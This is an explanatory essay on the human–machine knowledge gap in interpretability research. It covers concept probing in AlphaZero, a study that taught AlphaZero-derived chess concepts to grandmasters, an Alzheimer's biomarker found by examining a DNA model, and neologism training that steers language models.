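# The human–machine knowledge gap: should interpretability expand human understanding or constrain models?

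## What is the knowledge gap between people and machines, and how can it be closed?

Interpretability is the study of what trained AI models have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. Researchers mostly look inside a model for ideas that people already have, such as the sentiment of a sentence or a beak in a photograph. But some models now outperform the best human experts, and these models may have learned ideas that no person has thought of. To close such a gap, researchers can try to teach people the new ideas, or they can bring the model closer to human concepts and intentions.

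The usual example of this gap comes from the board game Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against the champion Lee Sedol. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, recalled in a Stanford lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing* (Kim, 2023), that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game made a top-ranked commentator go quiet and then call it a very strange move. AlphaGo won the game and the match. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general concept lay behind the move, some pattern on the board that human players had never noticed, and add that nobody understands it yet. Players can analyze the move at length afterwards, but Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, pointed out that they have no way to generalize it so that they could find the next such move themselves.

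However, the hidden concept is inferred from one surprising move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three places superhuman play could come from: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over old knowledge, and knowledge people don't have. AlphaGo also searched through many continuations before it moved, so finding out which of these was at work requires looking inside the network, not just at the move.

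### How a network represents a concept

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for a particular input is called the layer's activation.

Real activations can contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose a layer in a chess program produces the activation (2, 1, 0) for one position and (−1, 0, 3) for another, and that the direction (1, 2, −1), called a concept vector, represents "my king is safe". We score a position by multiplying each number in its activation by the matching number in the concept vector and adding the results, which mathematicians call taking the inner product. The first position scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and the second scores −1 + 0 − 3 = −4, so the king is safe in the first and in danger in the second. No single number in the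 activation represents king safety, which is why researchers often learn little by examining the numbers individually.

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and search for concepts as vectors of this sort. They concede that this assumes a lot about how networks store concepts, and that they may miss concepts stored differently. Still, researchers relying on this assumption have recovered a wide range of concepts from networks in several fields.

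The vector usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect one property from the activations. The researcher labels a set of inputs (king safe, king not safe) and fits the probe's weights until its scores match the labels. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, without human games. The researchers wrote 116 human chess concepts as small computer functions, took more from the conventional chess engine Stockfish, and trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, and kept the network's weights fixed while fitting each probe.

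For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps. After that, their accuracy rose from layer to layer and levelled off about halfway through the network's twenty blocks. Without a human teacher, AlphaZero had learned to encode many of the concepts that chess players talk about. But the probes for Stockfish's measure of threats improved and then declined as AlphaZero grew stronger. This may be because AlphaZero's concept of a threat had become less like the one that human programmers wrote into Stockfish, or because the network still encoded the human concept in a form that a simple probe can't read, and the probes can't distinguish between these explanations.

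### The two circles

Kim pictures the problem as two overlapping circles, M for what a machine represents or knows and H for what people represent or know. For a Go program, the overlap M ∩ H would include atari, the players' term for a stone that the opponent can capture on the next turn. The knowledge gap is M − H, the part of M outside H, and it includes whatever led to move 37. H − M is what people know and the machine doesn't, which for a Go program is nearly all human knowledge, including Kim's example that a dog is fluffy.

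Kim showed the circles in an invited talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), she put move 37 in the machine-only region and wanted the two spaces to overlap as much as possible. Her abstract, ICLR's *Beyond interpretability*, describes the goal as a language that would let people learn from AI and would shape both people and future AI. Her lecture slides, *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (Kim, 2023), separate two ways to increase the overlap. One is labelled "Expanding what we know", and the other is building machines that communicate better with people.

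Schut and colleagues then used the circles to frame a chess experiment, and Hewitt and colleagues reprinted them to argue for new words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to a setting in which a language model teaches its user through conversation.

In July 2025 Kim gave the opening talk at a workshop on "actionable" interpretability at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. One attendee wrote afterwards that Kim reserved the word "interpretability" for the direction from M to H and preferred "controllability" for the reverse, in which the machine's representation moves closer to human understanding. The conference's page for the talk, Kim (2025), in *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism*, has no slides or transcript, so the exact labels come only from that attendee's account. The labels fit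 Kim's published work. Hewitt and colleagues explain controlling a machine as specifying human concepts to it, and *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the same line of research, lists a follow-up paper with "controllability" in its title.

This use of "interpretability" is much narrower than usual, since most researchers apply the word to any study of a model's internals. It is clearer to call changes to H "expanding human understanding" and changes to M, or to what the model does with M, "constraining the model."

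### Describing, learning and reshaping

A lot of interpretability research only describes a model in concepts that people already have, which leaves both circles where they were. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2019), Kim gave the example of a model that diagnoses cancer. Doctors care about a patient's age and whether the patient has had chemotherapy. If researchers can show that the model also uses those factors, the doctors understand it better, but they learn no new medicine and the model doesn't change. The AlphaZero probes are also descriptive, as is TCAV, the method Kim was explaining in that interview. As AIhub describes it, people supply pictures of striped things, and researchers use the network's activations for those pictures to derive a "striped" vector and check whether the network's zebra predictions are sensitive to it.

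Expanding human understanding is more like learning a word from another culture. Kim's example is the Korean word *jeong*, a non-romantic attachment somewhere between liking and loving that only grows over time. Someone from elsewhere has to learn a fair amount about Korea to grasp it properly, and gains a new concept without changing *jeong* itself. Schut and colleagues similarly tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero.

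Correcting a spam filter is an example of constraining a model. When a user finds a plumber's invoice in the junk folder and clicks "not spam", the filter adjusts, and the next invoice reaches the inbox. The user hasn't learned how the filter sorts mail and doesn't need to.

Kim criticizes description and argues that the field spent years acting as if M and H were the same circle, with bad results. Her main example is the saliency map, which marks the pixels of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. In 2018 she and her colleagues scrambled the weights of a trained network, which made its predictions meaningless, and found that the saliency maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of the intact network. This is strong evidence against saliency maps but weaker evidence that machines have concepts people lack, because a tool that gives nearly the same result for a trained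 network and a scrambled one would fail even if the machine shared every human concept. For such cases, Kim proposed varying the input and watching the output, with enough samples to get a reliable answer, which requires no new concepts.

Kim's circles also obscure a difference between expanding human understanding and constraining a model. When the spam filter learns about the plumber, an item moves from H − M into the overlap, and M − H stays the same size. To shrink M − H from the machine's side, an engineer has to remove a concept from the model or stop the model acting on it. If the concept was useful, the model loses an ability. Without the idea behind move 37, for example, AlphaGo presumably wouldn't play it. Teaching people the idea also shrinks M − H, but leaves AlphaGo able to play the move. This seems to be the best argument for Kim's preference that can be drawn from the circles,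 though it assumes that somebody can learn the idea. An engineer who has to stop a harmful behaviour this week may not be able to wait for that.

Kim doesn't treat expanding human understanding and constraining models as competing goals. In the lecture abstract *Alignment and interpretability*, Kim (2024) argued that people who expand what they know can build better-aligned machines, meaning machines that act on human values. Hewitt and colleagues call understanding and control "two sides of the same coin". Both claims are about how engineering works in practice, so a drawing of two circles can't establish them.

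Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that scale alone will close the gap, since language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code within a few years, and their overlap with human knowledge has clearly grown. They answer that models still react to meaningless changes in a prompt in ways nobody can reason about, and that a superhuman system by definition does something people can't. Some measurements support their position. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, cites work in which the better object-recognition models often agreed less with human judgements of similarity. These results show that better performance doesn't guarantee convergence, but they are too limited to show that the gap will widen, because the models are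 old and most were built for vision.

### Where the circles mislead

The word "know" covers several different things here. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the chess study (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably. The journal version drops that wording but still puts concepts, knowledge and the capabilities that follow from them into a single set. Yet one can exist without another. A strong player may reliably find a certain kind of move without having any concept of it that she could state, and a network may carry information that it never uses.

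The three-number example shows how that can happen. Suppose the rest of the chess program chooses a move using only the sum of the first and third numbers. For the first position, (2, 1, 0), that sum is 2. Adding the whole king-safety vector to the activation gives (3, 3, −1), which raises the king-safety score from 4 to 10 but leaves the sum at 2. A probe would correctly show that this layer represents king safety, even though king safety has no influence on the move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs find correlation, not causation. To learn whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. Probe evidence that an item belongs in M is therefore of little use for predicting what the machine will do.

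A concept in the overlap between human and machine knowledge can still differ between the two. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a language model, now known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write the concept as sentiment with a small M attached, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has mapped. They expect careful inspection to reveal such differences in every concept that now seems shared. If they're right, M ∩ H is strictly speaking empty, and it is more useful to ask how close two concepts are and whether the difference matters for the task.

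H also depends on the person. A standard opening is in H for a club player but not for a beginner, so a chess program that teaches it to the beginner expands that person's understanding but not humanity's. To claim a discovery, researchers need people who know as much about the subject as anyone does. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ratings and tournaments identify the best players, and they recruited four top grandmasters. Kim admits that most fields have no such clear ranking; good doctors disagree among themselves, and it isn't obvious which of them a model should teach. H varies in other ways too. Muttenthaler and colleagues point to long-running research on whether people from different cultures, or children and adults, represent the world differently. Kim and colleagues expect that even experts who attended the same school and work on the same project would want different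 explanations, which is one reason they'd like the model to keep track of what its user knows.

Kim's lecture slides add another circle for what people *think* the machine knows. An unreliable tool can enlarge that circle without changing M or H, and this feels much like learning to the people using the tool.

### Bridging two systems, or making them more alike

Scientists who compare minds, brains and networks have their own terms for much of this, which are better suited to some of these difficulties. Muttenthaler and colleagues use "representational alignment" for the degree to which the internal representations of two systems agree. In one study they cite, people judged how similar pairs of images were, and their judgements correlated with the inner products of a network's final-layer activations for the same images. Researchers could make this comparison without deciding whether either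 system had the concept "dog".

The survey distinguishes measuring this agreement from two more ambitious aims. *Bridging* means bringing the representations of two systems into a shared space where researchers can compare them directly, usually without changing the systems. Neuroscientists do this when they map brain scans from different people onto common dimensions. *Increasing* alignment means updating at least one of the systems to make the two more similar, as when engineers train a small network to imitate a large one.

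Describing a network in concepts people already have counts as bridging, since a TCAV vector links a human concept to a direction in the network without changing the person or the network. Kim's two directions both count as increasing alignment, because the definition allows either system to be updated. In practice, it's nearly always the machine that is updated. The survey's examples of this aim are networks adjusted to predict human judgements, predict brain activity or copy other networks, and none involves a person learning from a network. Kim adds the insistence that people can be the ones who change.

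The distinction between bridging and increasing is less clear than the definitions suggest. In one study that the survey cites, most of the vision models agreed poorly with human similarity judgements. The researchers then learned a linear transformation, in effect a fixed re-weighting of each model's activations, which removed much of the disagreement. Muttenthaler and colleagues count this as increased alignment. But if the original network still runs unaltered, the transformation could equally be a bridge, and the model may behave just as it did before, even though its transformed representations look more human. More alignment is also not always better. In another cited study, the networks that learned best from a handful of examples had representations either very close to human ones or very far from them, and those in the middle did worst.

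## Can people learn something that only the machine knows?

Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that no human player had, then tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players. Probes need labelled examples, but people can't label examples of a concept they don't have, so the researchers had to take the labels from AlphaZero's own choices.

### Finding a concept without labels

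AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move (its policy) and an estimate of who is winning (its value). The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses those outputs to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero then plays the first move of the most promising one. Each search therefore produces one chosen line of play (a sequence of moves and replies) and many rejected ones.

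Schut and colleagues reasoned that a concept often accounts for the choice. The chosen line may contain more of something good, such as active pieces, or it may avoid something bad in the rejected line, such as the loss of a piece. In some positions the two lines are about equally good and the choice is arbitrary, so the researchers left those out. For each remaining position, they looked for a concept vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step:

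$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\; j \le \tilde{T}$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector, $z_t^{+}$ is the layer's activation at step $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the activation at step $t$ of a rejected line that branches off at step $j$. $T$ is the length of the line, and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest step at which the researchers took a rejected line. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed. The L1 norm, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it tends to make the vector sparse, with most entries exactly zero. The researchers wanted sparse vectors because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge, with irrelevant information removed.

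Taken literally, the formula allows a useless solution, a vector of zeros. This vector gives every position a score of 0, which satisfies all the inequalities, and it has the smallest possible norm. Any working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the others.

With that requirement added, a layer of just two numbers can show how the method works. Suppose the chosen line's activation minus the rejected line's is (2, 1) at the first step and (2, −1) at the second. The vector (0.7, 0.3) gives the chosen line a lead of 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 at the first step and 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 at the second, so it qualifies, with a norm of 1. The vector (0.5, 0) also qualifies, with a lead of exactly 1 at both steps, and its norm is only 0.5, which is the minimum. The layer's second number, which was higher for the chosen line at the first step but lower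 at the second, gets no weight.

The researchers searched two layers, each with 16,384 numbers. In a space that large, some vector will nearly always separate a few lines of play, even if it doesn't represent a concept. Comparing the chosen line with several rejected ones rules out some of these accidental vectors, but a vector that fits a single position is still very weak evidence of a concept.

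Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), tested the method on concepts that people already have. She fitted vectors to 80% of the labelled examples and checked whether the inequalities also held for the rest. At layer 19 they held 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for strategic themes from a set of test puzzles, and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. She also mixed a small amount of a theme's vector into the activations while the network chose its move, which could make it solve more of the puzzles on that theme. This shows an effect on the network's moves, which a probe's score does not. However, the test covered known themes, and the researchers relied on other checks for the new vectors.

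They looked for new concepts in positions where late training had changed AlphaZero's choice of move. They started with 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself from varied openings. From these they kept 3,974 positions in which two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move and the disagreement affected the stronger version's evaluation. Both versions already played better than any person, so their disagreements are more likely to involve ideas outside H.

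### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

The search produced many vectors that represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues tested whether another network could learn each concept from prototypes, which were further positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scored at least as high on the same vector as a rejected line at every step. As the student, they used the latest saved version from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished program's first choice in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This version could already play chess but rarely found these moves.

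The researchers randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set. They trained the student for 50 passes through the training set to bring its move probabilities closer to its teacher's, then counted how often the two picked the same move in the test set. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The students that trained on prototypes improved much more than the control students. AlphaZero had needed between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play to reach the same level. This suggests that the prototypes were efficient lessons. But the students that trained on them also beat the control students on random positions, so some of their improvement on the concept may have come from getting better at chess in general.

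This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% rule for picking a student, so it's unclear how many concepts failed because of the lesson itself. The test may also favour concepts that suit networks better than people, because the student, unlike a grandmaster, shares its teacher's architecture and part of its training history.

To find out whether AlphaZero's games contained anything new to people, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from its games and 17,184 from human games through its network. They computed the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. For example, the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (5, 0) all lie along one direction, so their rank is 1, and adding (0, 3) raises it to 2. At layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%.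 At layer 23, the other layer they searched, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions had almost the same rank in both sets (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for people), so the researchers concluded that a greater variety of boards didn't explain the extra directions.

Schut and colleagues describe rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. It is a loose proxy, because an unusual arrangement of pieces could push the activations in a new direction without involving any new idea. The raw positions have similar ranks, but this only partly rules out that possibility, since two sets of boards can have the same rank and still differ in many ways.

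For individual concepts, they used a novelty score. It measures how much better the concept vector can be rebuilt from directions in AlphaZero's games than from directions in human games:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h} \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a} \Big\rVert^2$$

The $u_i^{h}$ are directions from human games, the $u_i^{a}$ are directions from AlphaZero's games, $k$ is the number of directions used from each, and the $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the coefficients that give the closest fit.

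Suppose the concept vector is (1, 2), $k$ is 1, the human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The closest multiple of the human direction is (1, 0), which misses by (0, 2), a squared error of 4. The closest multiple of AlphaZero's direction is (0, 2), which misses by (1, 0), a squared error of 1. The novelty score is 4 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the concept passes. A concept vector of (2, 1) would score 1 − 4 = −3 and fail. With two directions from each set, both sets could rebuild any vector in the plane perfectly and the score would always be 0, so the comparison only works when $k$ is small enough to leave some error.

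The researchers tried a range of values for $k$ and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better at every value. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the teachability test and 17 or 18 (about 1.7%) passed both filters.

Both sides of the novelty score come from AlphaZero's network. The "human" directions describe how that network responds to positions from people's games, not what the players were thinking. A concept that grandmasters know well but rarely get to use could therefore be scored as new. The filter can show that a concept is unusual in human games, but only human experts can show whether they already know it.

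### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions. According to Schut, three were rated between 2700 and 2800 and the fourth between 2600 and 2700. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four new ones after it. The players had little time and each puzzle took a lot of analysis, so the researchers gave them different concepts to cover more in total.

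In phase 1, the players looked for the best continuation in each puzzle without help. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero chose. In phase 3, they attempted new puzzles. The researchers assigned puzzles to phase 1 or phase 3 at random, never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Extra puzzles solved |
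|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

Every player improved, though the fourth improved by only one puzzle. The journal article gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the six-point gain listed beside it fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the thesis.

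The players' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But a standard error that small doesn't fit their other numbers. With the gains and losses spread as evenly as the totals allow, the standard error would still be at least 0.30, and the average gain would be less than three standard errors above zero. A cruder check gives even weaker support. If the teaching had no effect and each score was as likely to fall as to rise, eight or more of the ten changes would be rises about 5.5% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

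### What the players did and didn't learn

On one concept, a player went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two. In one of the phase 1 puzzles, this player developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. The pawn push weakens Black's king, and a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White has traded nine points for six and gets only long-term pressure in return. White still stands better, but would be lost if Black's pawn were not on h6.

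In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to d2 that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The player called d2 a useful square for the queen but said the pawn break was "not natural".

Grandmasters already know how to provoke weaknesses, sacrifice material and improve the placement of their pieces. What was new was combining these ideas in positions where the usual principles advise against it. Schut and colleagues count new connections between existing concepts as part of M − H, so this fits their definition, but they admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. To interpret the concept, they built a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones that people had labelled, and found links from this concept to "space" and "recapture". But Schut reports that the graph contains 180,609 of 625,681 possible links, or 29%, so a link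 to "space" doesn't narrow down the meaning much.

A player might solve two more puzzles just from a feel for the positions, so the results don't show that the player could now recognize or explain the concept.

The players' scores didn't improve on the other five concepts, and fell on two of them. Schut noticed that in phase 3 the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose a different one, which counted as wrong. She suggests that they may have learned the concept and still fallen back on more familiar strategies. If so, the scores understate what they learned, although a player who considers AlphaZero's move and rejects it hasn't learned when to use the concept.

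### Could practice explain the improvement?

The study had no control group, and Schut acknowledges that it didn't test the players on a concept they hadn't been taught. After seeing AlphaZero's answers to 12 or 16 puzzles, a player might have learned that the answer was usually a strange-looking move and started searching for one, which alone could raise the scores in phase 3. Schut and colleagues reply that top players already look for such ideas routinely, so the hint should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. Schut adds that the players have worked with chess engines for years, and that learning to think more like an engine would be useful in itself.

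The study set out to show that people can acquire particular concepts from inside AlphaZero. A general habit of looking for engine-like moves would be useful, but it wouldn't show that. The experiment with student networks makes the worry that players learned only such a habit more serious, because it did include a control, and training on one concept's prototypes also improved play on unrelated positions.

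The scoring has a similar problem: it counted only AlphaZero's answer as correct, so the test measures agreement with AlphaZero. A player got no credit for finding a different move of equal strength, and could score higher by learning to imitate AlphaZero's style without playing better. Because AlphaZero is much stronger than any of the players, agreeing with it is usually, but not always, a sign of good play.

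The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty between phases. Random assignment stops the researchers from favouring one phase, but can't guarantee balance with so few puzzles. When a concept has only four puzzles in each phase, one easy puzzle can move the score by 25 percentage points.

A stronger study would teach each player some concepts and test the player on both those and others. Improvement on the untaught concepts would show how much of the gain came from practice. A second group could learn the concepts the first group wasn't taught, so that differences in difficulty would cancel out. Other strong players could try the puzzles beforehand to measure how hard they are. An independent engine could score each answer by how much worse it is than the best move, which would give credit for good moves that AlphaZero didn't choose. Players could also sort new positions by concept or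 explain the idea in their own words, and take another test some weeks later.

It would also need many more people. Suppose half of the 21-point gain came from practice, and a control group practised on other positions. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the remaining difference at the usual 5% threshold would take over 300 test puzzles in each group, or nearly 30 players per group solving 12 puzzles each. Testing the same players on taught and untaught concepts would reduce that number, but probably not to four. There aren't 60 chess champions in the world, and weaker players may be learning something that champions already know. Schut and colleagues call their study preliminary and the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

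### From chess moves to blood samples

In medicine, researchers can check what a model has learned against the world rather than against the model's own answers. The company Prima Mente built a model called Pleiades to analyze chemical marks on DNA. Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the loose fragments that circulate in a person's blood. Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined how Pleiades does this and identified the lengths of the fragments as a possible signal, which Goodfire presents as a new class of biomarker for Alzheimer's.

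To test the idea, Goodfire trained a much simpler model using only features of fragment length. It reached an AUROC of 0.78, which means that if one person with the disease and one without it are chosen at random, the model gives the person with the disease a higher score 78% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Fragment length is already a human concept, so people need to learn only its connection with the disease. Once somebody has stated that connection, other scientists can test it without access to Pleiades or any knowledge of how the network represents it.

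The chess study has no equivalent of this last step, because its concepts remained vectors and sets of puzzles. No one could state them precisely enough for a player outside the study to look for them. In this respect, the Alzheimer's work is the clearer example of expanding human understanding, if the connection holds up.

An AUROC of 0.78 in a pilot study is promising, but it doesn't establish the finding. Goodfire says the project's difficulties included limited data, confounders and uncertainty about which signals would generalize to new patients. It also says the samples were taken in different ways. If patients' blood was handled differently from other people's, for example, the fragments could differ in length for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's, and both Pleiades and the simple model would pick that up. Another group needs to test the finding on new patients, with all the blood processed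 in the same way.

Good results for Pleiades itself can't replace that test. The biotechnology publication GEN reported that the model had an 89% success rate in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in real-world clinical cohorts, or 97% when combined with protein biomarkers. But the model analyzes much more than fragment length, so it could be accurate even if fragment length turned out to be a poor signal in new patients.

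### What does looking inside add?

People were learning from chess programs without looking inside them long before anyone searched their activations for new concepts. Players use engines to evaluate positions and moves, and they have studied AlphaZero's games to pick out patterns by hand. The book *Game Changer* analyzes in detail some motifs that recur in AlphaZero's play, and Schut and colleagues mention that others have asked whether human players have been adopting ideas from its games.

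The researchers object that this approach studies M through the lens of H. Someone who replays AlphaZero's games tends to notice the patterns that chess players already have names for. In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. A spectator could easily take this for an isolated oddity. The researchers could use the concept vector to find other positions in which the same direction in the network favours AlphaZero's plan, and build a lesson from them.

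But the grandmasters saw only positions and AlphaZero's chosen lines, as they would with any strong chess engine. Analysis of the network's internals only determined which positions they saw. So even if the teaching caused all of the improvement, the results don't show that looking inside the network was necessary. The grandmasters might have improved just as much by studying a dozen of AlphaZero's best surprising moves, chosen by a good coach.

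The student networks learned more from prototypes than from random positions, which is some evidence that the selection mattered. Random positions are a weak baseline, though. A researcher could instead select positions by outputs alone, for example by taking those where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree. Schut and colleagues used this method to decide where to search for concepts. To find out what the vectors add, they would have to teach one group of players with prototypes and another with positions picked this way, giving both groups the same time and the same kind of solutions.

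Researchers can also use a model's outputs and internals to answer different parts of a question. McGrath and colleagues studied which openings AlphaZero chose at different points in training. They found that its knowledge of openings developed rapidly at around the time their probes began to work. AlphaZero's moves alone showed when its play changed, and the probes helped identify what it was learning to represent.

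Studying a model's internals should add more when its outputs are uninformative. An expert can replay a chess move, vary it and argue about it. But a diagnostic model may output only a probability of disease, and people couldn't learn much about the reasons behind these probabilities even from thousands of them. When describing a collaboration with the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire made a related point about genomics models, whose inputs are DNA sequences that people can't read the way they read text.

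Even here, researchers have alternatives to looking inside the model. They could change the fragment lengths in the input and see whether the model's prediction changes, or skip the model and test fragment length directly in patients' data. But Goodfire describes Prima Mente as choosing among thousands of possible biomarkers, and laboratories can't follow up all of them. Examining the model's internals mainly saves research time, because it can suggest which biomarkers to try first. Evidence that a biomarker works still has to come from patients.

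To help chess players learn more from AlphaZero's outputs, Schut and colleagues suggest letting them try their own moves against it and see how it responds, instead of only reading its preferred line. A player who can't see why the natural rook capture fails could make the capture and watch what happens. Users of language models can go further and ask about the reasons in words.

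## Can a language model's concepts be put into words that people understand?

Asking a model for its reasons helps only if the user and the model mean the same thing by their words. When a user asks for a good answer, the model's notion of "good", which it learned in training, differs from the user's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people can't understand AI using only the words they already have. They want people to coin new words (neologisms) for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that people want to teach machines.

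A neologism has to be at a useful level of detail. A word for everything going on inside a model at one moment would be too specific to reuse, and a word like "style" is too broad to convey much. In their proof of concept, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim made one word that controlled the length of a language model's answers and another that made the answers more varied.

New words may not be necessary, though. English has no word for *jeong*, Kim's example of a Korean concept, but an English phrase can convey some of it and a longer explanation can convey more. Perhaps machine concepts are like this too. Later experiments compared new words with descriptions in ordinary English.

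### How researchers teach a model a new word

A language model first replaces each token (a word or part of a word) in a text with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained only their embeddings, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

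Suppose the researchers want a word that means "in a single sentence". They start with a copy of the embedding of a neutral word, such as "accurate". They take an ordinary question, add "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and pair this prompt with two answers: a one-sentence answer from a stronger model, and the kind of long answer that the model gives by default. They then adjust the embedding in many small steps so that the model comes to favour the one-sentence answers:

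$$\min_{e} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{+}, y^{-})\right]$$

Here $e$ is the new embedding, $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ is the wanted answer, $y^{-}$ is the default answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls when the model makes $y^{+}$ more probable, either relative to $y^{-}$ or in absolute terms. If the loss depended only on the relative probability, training could lower it by making both answers less probable, as long as the probability of $y^{-}$ fell further.

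The examples define the word, so the same procedure can teach a model a human concept or help people learn a model's concept. If people choose examples of a human concept, the word constrains what the model does. If the examples are answers that a model rates highly, the word names that model's notion of "good", and people can try to learn it by using the word and asking about it. Either way, the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word. In these experiments, the model could read the new words but couldn't write them, so they aren't yet a shared language.

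Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They trained a new word for each concept on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 new questions. They then measured how far the word moved the model's answers from its default toward the training answers. For "single sentence", the default answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average down to about two sentences.

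They also asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description or a synonym it had generated.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
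| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words did better than the descriptions on average, but one concept, the frequent use of "like", accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the new words average 90% and the descriptions 92%, although the 127% for wrong answers somewhat inflates the descriptions' average. Five more complex concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for controlling language models, gave a similar result. The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 out of 2, and prompts describing the concept in English scored between 1.72 and 1.92.

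So new words can constrain a model well, but these results are only weak evidence that existing vocabulary isn't enough. People already had words for all seven simple concepts, and the researchers got the training answers by asking a stronger model for them in English.

A concept that they call "likely" is a better test because no everyday word describes it. An answer counts as likely if a stronger Gemini model gives it a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma's answers met this standard 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time with the new word. But with the new word for "short" instead, 72% of the answers were likely, so the model may have learned mainly that likely answers are short.

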